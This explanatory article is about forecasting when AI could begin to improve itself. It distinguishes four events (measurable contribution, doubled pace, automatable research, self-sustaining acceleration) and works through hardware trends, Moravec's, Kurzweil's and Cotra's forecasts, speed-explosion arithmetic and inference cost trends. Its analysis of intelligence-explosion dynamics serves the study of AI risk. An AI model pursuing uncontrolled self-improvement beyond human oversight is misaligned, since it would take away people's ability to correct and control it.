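# Forecasting when AI could begin to improve itself, from the cost and speed of inference and from hardware trends

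## What would count as AI beginning to improve itself?

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for a process in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more or better research. Writers have discussed the possibility since the late 1950s. It became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies handed much of their programming, and then some of their experiments, to their own models. Forecasters now try to predict when the process will start, but people use "recursive self-improvement" for at least four different events. Someone who expects one of them next year may expect another in ten years, or never. Telling them apart requires some background on how companies make and run models.

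### Training, inference and compute

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes and generates text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Later, the developer gives the model tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing a program that has to pass tests, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

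Inference means running the finished model, which produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token takes computation, which is why companies usually charge by the token. The finished model is a file, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Given access to a computer, each copy can work as an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the result and picks the next thing to try. A junior AI researcher spends much of the day doing the same, so the price of tokens is roughly the price of this kind of research labour.

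AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute is used for the final training of a model. Experiment compute is used to try out research ideas, often in smaller runs whose weights customers never use. Inference compute is used to run models for customers and the company's own staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, though they get most of the public attention. So an AI researcher with good ideas would still need many chips to test them.

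Developers improve models by using more training compute and by finding better methods. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A method that gets the same result with a third of the compute therefore triples efficiency. One simple measure is the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 model. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so a company that triples both in a year increases its effective compute ninefold.

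The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes a better method is equally valuable at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Some improvements therefore help only companies that also have the computing power for larger training runs.

Effective compute is an input to AI progress. Many forecasters measure the output, capability, with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one number, so that models remain comparable after the older tests have become too easy. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where students sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula in which a model's expected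 score on a benchmark is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Benchmarks differ in how sharply scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a move from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate works out to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, if effective compute grew ninefold every year, scores would rise by about 14 points a year.

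A model's overall score also doesn't show how its ability varies by field or how well it does real work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

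### Four events with one name

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because writers use it so inconsistently, and they define narrower terms in its place. Their definitions, with a threshold that the AI company Anthropic has adopted, yield four events:

1. *Measurable contribution.* AI does a measurable share of the research that produces its successors.
2. *Doubled pace.* AI makes overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much.
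3. *Research automatability.* AI could match human researchers' technical improvements without them, at equal cost.
4. *Self-sustaining acceleration.* AI progress keeps speeding up although human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

AI already contributes measurably to its own development. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays of running time for every human workday in the research division. But no natural date marks when this contribution began, because AI's share of the work depends entirely on what one counts, and good decisions are harder to count than code. OpenAI cautioned, in a statement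 that ITPro quotes, that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind such figures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines a doubled pace more exactly. The July 2026 version counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at baseline. The baseline is the fastest extended progress, over at least three model generations, that the company saw without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double what the company would otherwise have expected, and automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling.

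The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, double the pace means 9 × 9, an 81-fold increase, and not an 18-fold one. Suppose the company's training compute still only triples. Better methods must then supply a factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers, in turn, need more than a threefold speed-up to deliver that, because they depend on experiment compute as well as on their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the labour uplift required at roughly four to nine times. (Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already passed the threshold; the company had said only that it might do so imminently.)

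Research automatability refers to what AI *could* do. Cunningham and colleagues stress that humans might keep their research jobs even after AI could do them, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. Progress also need not speed up immediately. A company that replaced its staff with equally productive AI at the same cost would at first get the same research as before.

Other definitions are similar. Anthropic's policy has an alternative test for the same threshold, met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system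 that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and sets no condition on price.

### Why people expect automation to bring acceleration

Many people treat research automatability and self-sustaining acceleration as one event. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The most quoted version is from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

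Good's premises imply a machine that can design a better machine, but they do not settle whether each step comes sooner than the last, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Yudkowsky, who quotes the passage, recast the problem as one about growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", which is the right way to see it. The question is how much a better researcher gains by spending its effort on a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why this gain may be disappointing. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and something other than intelligence, such as chips or data, may limit progress.

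As a hypothetical example, suppose AI does all the research at a company that never buys another chip, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year. Each doubling raises the AI researchers' output by 50%, but the next one requires 80% more work. The second doubling therefore takes 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 years and the third takes 1.44, so progress slows even though research is fully automated.

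If each doubling instead raises output by 120%, the second doubling takes 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.82 years, the third takes 0.67, and the acceleration sustains itself. If those ratios never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into five and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for that extreme, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They think the ratios would likely change as bottlenecks appeared, so a real acceleration could be temporary.

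Acceleration can also begin before full automation, because the definition holds human labour constant but doesn't require it to be zero. A company with a constant staff of a thousand could in principle progress faster each year because each new model makes its staff more productive by a larger factor. So research automatability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for self-sustaining acceleration, and a forecast of one cannot be used as a forecast of the other.

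### Three hard cases

For decades, chip designers have used software running on existing chips to design better ones, which then run better design software. This meets the loosest definition of self-improvement, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in human history does too. If the design software contains a trained model, its work counts only toward AI's measurable contribution. The semiconductor industry needed ever more research effort to keep up its rate of progress, which shows that a feedback loop can run for a very long time without self-sustaining acceleration.

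The second case is a coding model that repairs the training process behind its successors. Anthropic describes a similar incident, in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days.

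The model was not improving itself here, because the repair did not change its own weights. Later models benefit, and they would have benefited equally if a rival's model had found the flag. The episode is good evidence that the model made a measurable contribution, although a human chose the problem. But a tenfold saving on one fault is weak evidence about the pace of a whole year's progress, much of which may depend on waiting for experiments to finish.

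The third case is a model that could do all of the research but costs too much to use. If it costs twenty times as much as the human staff, it fails both Cunningham and colleagues' test of equal cost and Anthropic's looser test. If the price of inference then falls tenfold, the model costs twice as much as the staff, so it passes Anthropic's test but still fails Cunningham and colleagues'. Research can therefore become automatable under one test or both without any change in what models can do.

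Companies already face a mild form of this choice. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is not justified for many tasks. But a company in a race might pay twenty times as much for research that arrives sooner. The expensive model could then double the pace of progress years before it passed any test based on cost.

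### What each kind of evidence can date

Records of use, such as the share of code written by AI or the hours that agents run, can show when AI began to contribute measurably. If the pace of progress doubles, an index like the ECI should rise more steeply, but it takes several model releases to distinguish a real change from noise. Analysts then have to estimate how much of the change came from extra chips or staff.

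The price of inference is relevant to whether research can be automated, but only alongside evidence that models can do the work. A model that cannot complete a research project will not replace any researchers, however cheap it is.

Both automatability and the doubled pace depend on how fast each AI copy works and how many copies can run. Forecasters distinguish serial speed, the tokens per second that one copy produces, from throughput, the tokens per second that a set of chips produces across all copies. A company with enough chips to run two hundred AI researchers could replace a staff of two thousand only if each copy worked about ten times as fast as a person. High serial speed also shortens the steps that have to happen one after another, which extra copies cannot do.

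Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by a given amount, and how much that research then improves the next model. Prices and chip counts don't measure the strength of this feedback. A researcher's output could become cheap, fast and plentiful while good ideas became harder to find even faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that forecasters have almost no evidence on how much better models increase research, though they have years of data on prices and hardware.

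## Can Moore's law date the start of self-improvement?

Since the 1970s, some forecasters have used computer hardware trends alone to try to predict when machine intelligence will arrive, usually relying on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some estimate how much computation a mind needs, then use the trend to find the year when that much will be affordable. Others suppose that programs running on chips will do the research that improves chips, so each improvement brings the next one sooner.

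### What Moore predicted, and what people call Moore's law

By April 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had drawn a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, and that number was doubling every year. Packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips are defective that the saving disappears. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore extended the line ten years to 65,000 components in 1975, which is ten doublings from about 64. Moore thought the longer-term rate was "a bit more uncertain", in a passage that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reprints. In 1975, by then at Intel, Moore lowered the rate to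 a doubling every two years, the version most people quote.

So the original claim was about components and their cost. People now also use "Moore's law" for the speed of chips and the amount of computing power in the world, which the original claim did not cover.

For decades the confusion did little harm, because smaller transistors also switched faster, so the speed of a single processor rose along with the transistor count. Yudkowsky notes that the trend in serial processor speed broke down in 2004, while transistor density kept to its trend. Since then, designers have used the extra transistors mainly to do more things at once. AI chips are an extreme case, running thousands of multiplications in parallel.

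Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Total computing power grows faster than performance per dollar because companies also buy more chips every year.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
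|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (1971–2014) | about 1.4× a year | 2 years |
| Serial speed of one processor | trend broke down in 2004 | none |
| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× a year | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× a year | 9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× a year | 5.2 months |

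Training compute, in the last row, most directly affects what models can do, and Moore's law explains rather little of its growth. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by a 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth and bigger budgets for the rest. Chips could plausibly keep improving at this rate for a long time, but budgets can't keep growing this fast, because ten more years would multiply the cost of a training run by more than 250,000.

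### Reading a date off the hardware curve

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, nervous tissue whose function engineers understand well enough to imitate. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by volume gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

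Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue matched a general-purpose computer with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support for the estimate, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

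Moravec also needed a price to estimate a date. A few supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the target speed, but nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He therefore asked when a $1,000 computer would reach 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, and estimated the 2020s by extrapolation.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold in about twenty-five years, without any new discovery about what intelligence requires. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, from a count of the brain's switching operations. In the mid-1980s, the retina method, scaled up by the number of neurons, gave 10<sup>13</sup>. Scaling by volume instead raised it to 10<sup>14</sup>.

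Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, assumed that a functional simulation of the brain needs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. Kurzweil's more famous date for the "singularity", 2045, comes from a longer calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A year's purchases would then supply 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second, as much as ten billion human brains at 10<sup>16</sup> each. By the mid-2040s, a year's purchases would supply a billion times more. The calculation combines a hardware curve with a guess about how much computation would transform society, and does not depend on machines doing research.

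The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computation in 2023 that he had predicted. That amount, roughly 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, matches Moravec's target for the 2020s, so Moravec's hardware forecast was about right and Kurzweil's was too optimistic. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, $1,000 would buy the amount Kurzweil predicted for 2023 by about 2035. In the 1990s, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared several estimates of the brain's computing power and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which has not yet ended.

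But Moravec forecast hardware much better than he forecast AI. The models that now write most of Anthropic's code run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers. The largest of these data centres has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. The price condition made more sense for a machine that replaces one worker than it does for software that a company trains once, at enormous cost, and then copies.

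Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, dealt with this by estimating the computation needed to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Evolution and childhood are the closest things to training that a brain goes through, but neither is an obvious match. Cotra therefore used six "anchors", which Epoch AI explains in its own guide to the model:

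- The *evolution* anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- The *lifetime* anchor counts what one brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- Three *neural network* anchors assume a model with about the brain's processing power, and take its training needs from measured trends in machine learning.
- The *genome* anchor ties the size of the model to the amount of information in human DNA.

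The lifetime anchor multiplies Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, by thirty-two years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude larger because it covers every animal that ever had neurons. The model spread 90% of its weight over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. It then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when each amount of computation would become affordable. The median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

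That median now looks much too late. The *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* (2026) says the forecast was right in its central premise, that more training compute would keep producing more capable models, but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The forecast went wrong on growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that effective compute had grown faster than Cotra assumed.

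Algorithms account for part of the gap. For some anchors, the 2020 model assumed that better methods would halve the training compute needed for a given capability about every three years, which is roughly a fourfold reduction over six years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 2.5-fold gain every year, which would reduce the compute needed about 240-fold over the same period.

### A threshold that moves

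In the 1970s, before any of these forecasts, Moravec disagreed with his doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, about whether computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy held that they already were, and joked that the field was missing a few Newtons and Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers needed to be a million times more powerful.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) sided with McCarthy and considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware. He thought researchers were not close to finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating hardware trends was of little use for predicting dates. Kurzweil conceded part of this in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he described the hardware forecast as widely accepted and the software as the controversial part.

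The objection is a good one because the computation a mind needs depends on the program. A 2019 estimate of the compute required for GPT-2's abilities would have been 700 times too high by 2026. A brain provides one example, the amount that evolution's design uses. Better designs may need less, and the first designs that people find may need far more.

This can be put into a formula. Suppose available compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the requirement falls by a factor *e*. If the requirement today is *G* times what is available, the two meet after log *G* ÷ log(*g* × *e*) years. The formula also gives the cost of a mistake. If someone's estimate of the brain is wrong by a factor of a thousand (the difference between Kurzweil's figure for a functional simulation and his figure for a detailed one), the date moves by:

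- about 17 years, if only chip performance per dollar improves, at 1.49-fold a year;
- about 4 years, if training compute grows fivefold a year;
- under 3 years, if algorithmic efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year.

So fast growth makes the brain estimate matter less, which is some defence of the method. It also makes the date depend on budgets continuing to rise 3.5-fold a year. A forecaster who expects spending to level off soon is back near the top of that list, with the brain estimate mattering a great deal. (Algorithmic progress would soften this, if it continued without the extra compute.)

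The formula still leaves out the harder half of Chalmers' objection. It assumes that a method exists for turning enough compute into the ability in question, and that researchers only have to make it cheaper. In 2010 nobody could show that such a method existed. Since then, large neural networks have turned compute into ability across a very wide range of tasks, so the objection has lost much of its force. It keeps some, because hardware trends can't show whether the models that fell short in Hong's test of real work need more compute or a different method.

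The threshold of "as much computation as a brain" also doesn't match the event that people want to date, whether that is when AI started to contribute measurably to research or when a company's progress doubles. AI started to contribute while it was much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

The feedback argument picks up at the point where the threshold argument ends, and assumes that AI has reached human level and can do chip research. If computing speed normally doubles every two years with human researchers, what happens to that rate when the researchers are programs that run on the new chips?

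Each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast, so two years of thinking fits into half the calendar time. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months. Call the total *S*:

*S* = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …

Each term is half the one before, so halving the whole series only removes its first term, which gives *S* ÷ 2 = *S* − 2. Therefore *S* = 4, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

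Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published on the web in 1996: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Chalmers distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either speed or intelligence could increase without the other. But the two explosions combine easily. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the process at some point, probably far above the human level.

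Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, but Solomonoff's version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), lets the number of machine researchers grow while their speed stays fixed. The research community grows each year by the money spent on AI computers times the computing power a dollar buys, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. The cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once the machines match them in number.

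The result depends heavily on spending. If each year's budget could at first buy machines equal to the whole human community, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth, they take more than twenty-one. Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic. Ten thousand brain-equivalent machines would cost $100 million in about 2025, and spending a steady $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which in science usually means that the equations have broken down. The essay instead forecast that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

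Feedback of this kind leads to infinity in some mathematical models but not in others. Kurzweil shows that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If the rate is proportional to any higher power of knowledge, such as its square, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite universe, so he chose an intermediate equation, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. All three equations describe machines that help to build better machines, but they differ in the strength of the feedback, which we can't infer just from knowing that the feedback exists.

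Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the original series. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) told a mailing list that the series was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not plausible as an actual scenario, since nothing justified an endless run of doublings. The 1996 article, which Yudkowsky later marked obsolete, had put the singularity in 2021.

The later, more careful version keeps the idea without the number. Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law must depend on what engineers do, not just on the passage of time, so faster engineers should produce faster progress. The naive sum of 36 months, based on an 18-month doubling time, might be badly wrong even if the direction is right. An imagined critic in the same paper replies that this depends on how quickly chips become harder to improve, a "difficulty" that nobody has ever measured.

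### When each doubling takes more work

Seven years later, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published something close to that measurement in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, because the number of researchers had grown that much while transistor counts went on doubling at about the same rate. This is an "effective number of researchers", calculated by adding up research spending at some forty semiconductor firms and equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers.

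To check whether the 18-fold increase in work undermines the series, we can spread it over the 43 years. At one doubling every two years, that period contains 21.5 doublings. The 21.5th root of 18 is about 1.144, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before.

With this included in the series, the researchers are twice as fast after the first doubling but have 14% more to do, so the second takes 2 × 1.144 ÷ 2 = 1.14 years. The third takes 0.65 years and the fourth 0.37. Each term is 0.572 times the last, so the total is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.572), or about 4.7 years. The half-century trend of ideas getting harder to find therefore delays the point at which speed becomes infinite by only eight months.

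The answer hardly depends on how research spending is measured. Of the several measures Bloom and colleagues tried, the lowest shows an 8-fold rise, which gives about 4.5 years. Counting Intel alone gives a rise of nearly 350-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971, but even that gives only 5.8 years. For the series to stop converging, the work would have to double with every doubling of the transistor count, which over 21.5 doublings means a three-million-fold increase. Yudkowsky reports that the researcher Carl Shulman made the same point by noting that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

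Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, objects that "harder" is the wrong word. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took more people. That is a fair complaint about the economics, but it doesn't affect the series, which is based on doublings regardless of how many transistors each one adds.

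A more serious problem is that Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density, while the series depends on researchers thinking faster. Since 2004, new chip generations have mostly provided more parallel computation. For AI researchers, this means more copies for the same money, as in Solomonoff's equations, but not necessarily faster ones. More copies help less than more speed because some duplicate each other's work and some discoveries have to wait for others. Yudkowsky observes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new generations twice as fast.

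Bloom and colleagues allow for duplication in a robustness check, where research output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. Doubling the researchers then raises output by 68%. But under the same assumption, the historical 14% increase in researchers raised useful work by only 11%. The ratio becomes 1.106 ÷ 1.682 = 0.658, and the total rises to about 5.8 years. The series therefore converges even when the gains come from adding researchers, provided that research is the only source of delay.

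### When part of the work can't go faster

The argument fails on that last condition, because chip research requires physical work as well as thinking. Engineers have to manufacture test chips, measure them, fix the process and build a production line, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to process a silicon wafer. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effective researchers includes spending on equipment for this work, because it divides all research spending by a wage.

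Suppose one year of each two-year cycle is work of this kind, and the other is thinking time that halves with each doubling. With no increase in difficulty, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, approaching a lower limit of one year. The next table includes the 14% increase in difficulty and adds a case with a much smaller fixed part. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

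| Assumption | First four doublings (years) | Ten doublings (years) | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | never |
| Original series | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4 years |
| 14% more work each time | 2, 1.14, 0.65, 0.37 | 4.7 | 4.7 years |
| Same, with 1 year fixed | 2, 1.57, 1.33, 1.19 | 12.3 | never |
| Same, with 0.2 years fixed | 2, 1.23, 0.79, 0.54 | 6.2 | never |

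Any fixed part, however small, keeps the pace of progress from becoming infinite, though progress can still accelerate. With a year fixed, chip progress can at most double its pace, and with ten weeks fixed it could become ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. The size of the fixed part therefore matters far more than the difficulty of the research, but nobody has measured it as carefully as Bloom and colleagues measured the difficulty. The one-year figure is only an illustration.

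There are reasons to think it is large. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In the original series the first improved chips are ready after two years, so a new data centre full of them would open just after the fourth year, when the series has already reached infinity. A company could put new chips into existing buildings sooner, but it would still have to manufacture them, and in the fourth year of the series the doublings come months, then days, apart.

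Moravec, however, reports that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to under nine months as engineers moved during the 1980s from drafting boards to workstations that automated more and more steps of chip and computer design. The doubling time of computer performance also fell, from two years to 18 months and then to about 12 months by the late 1990s, which looks very like the early terms of the series.

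The doubling time didn't keep getting shorter. For AI chips, performance per dollar now doubles every 1.7 years. Moravec used a different measure, so the comparison is rough, but designers today have far more powerful computers than those of the 1990s, and the doublings haven't become correspondingly shorter. People still did most of the thinking, so this isn't a test of fully automated research. It does show that tools can improve enormously while the pace of the whole process stays about the same.

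AI researchers might be able to shrink the fixed part too. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect some of this. Companies have little reason to invest in faster equipment while human thought is the slowest step, but once thought is cheap and fast, they will put their money into whichever step is then slowest. He tests whether a field is limited by thought or by equipment by looking at whether the equipment sits idle. A laboratory that closes at night so that its staff can sleep must depend more on brains than on instruments, whereas astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time. Chip making looks more like astronomy, since the factories run day and night. More investment might well produce faster equipment, but Yudkowsky concedes that moving investment to the slowest step doesn't guarantee that the step becomes fast.

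### From chips to algorithms

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. He thought an AI would become more capable by finding better algorithms or spreading onto existing hardware long before it relied on a factory for new chips. This seems right, and feedback through chip design wouldn't count towards self-sustaining acceleration anyway, which is defined with chips held fixed.

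The same arithmetic applies to algorithms, but the numbers for chips don't. For chips, the work required grows by a factor of about 1.14 with each doubling, and the argument assumes that research output grows by a factor of 2. The corresponding factors for the hypothetical AI company in the previous section were 1.8 and 1.5. We can't infer the real values for AI research from transistor counts. Doubling training efficiency doesn't necessarily double how much an AI researcher gets done in a day, whereas doubling the researcher's speed would.

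Better algorithms don't require new chips, so a company can load an improved model onto its existing hardware within hours. Testing a new method still requires experiments, and large ones take weeks or months however fast the researcher thinks. The time that can't be shortened is probably smaller than in chip making, so a bigger speed-up is possible than the one-year row of the table shows.

Even with all of these values, the start date of the series would still be unknown. The first term begins when AI can do the research, and Yudkowsky had to use a hardware threshold to date that moment and arrive at 2021. Hardware trends affect the date less directly than the threshold forecasts assumed, by helping to make a model's work cheap enough to use in place of a person's.

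## When does AI research work become cheaper than human research work?

For some research tasks, a model's work is already far cheaper than a person's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 designed machine-learning experiments better than the best expert hired for each task, at an average cost of $282 a run compared with $9,123 for the expert. But each task could be scored quickly and reliably, unlike most research.

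Tokens are only part of the cost of a finished piece of research. A company also pays for the chips that run the experiments, failed attempts, and staff to check the results. Analysts have years of data on token prices and very little on the cost of checking, so they focus mostly on token price trends.

### The price of a fixed score

To measure how fast AI work is getting cheaper, analysts pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. List prices per token don't measure this, because a token from a 2026 model is usually worth more than one from a 2023 model.

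In 2025, Epoch AI used six benchmarks and about three years of prices to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. A curve fitted to the record-low prices between those dates, for models that scored at least as well as GPT-4, falls 40-fold a year.

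Across all the benchmarks and score levels, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The top of that range is not very reliable. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, based on data from four models. Extrapolating that fall to a full year gives a rate near 900-fold. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

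WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, is closer to research work. In 2023, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Two years later, Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for about $0.0014 per task. Across all score levels, the cost of reaching a given score halved roughly every two months, or fell about 64-fold a year. This estimate is approximate because it uses 2025 prices for every model, and some older models may have cost more when they were released.

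Prices per token also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can cost less per token but more per question. Newer models can also use fewer tokens, which can lower the cost per question even when each token costs more. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% right in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the whole run cost about a third as much.

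In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the price of complete benchmark runs. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that tracks them. They then multiplied the cheapest provider's price for each model by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted an equation relating the price of a run to the score and the date. The date term gives the annual fall in price at a constant score.

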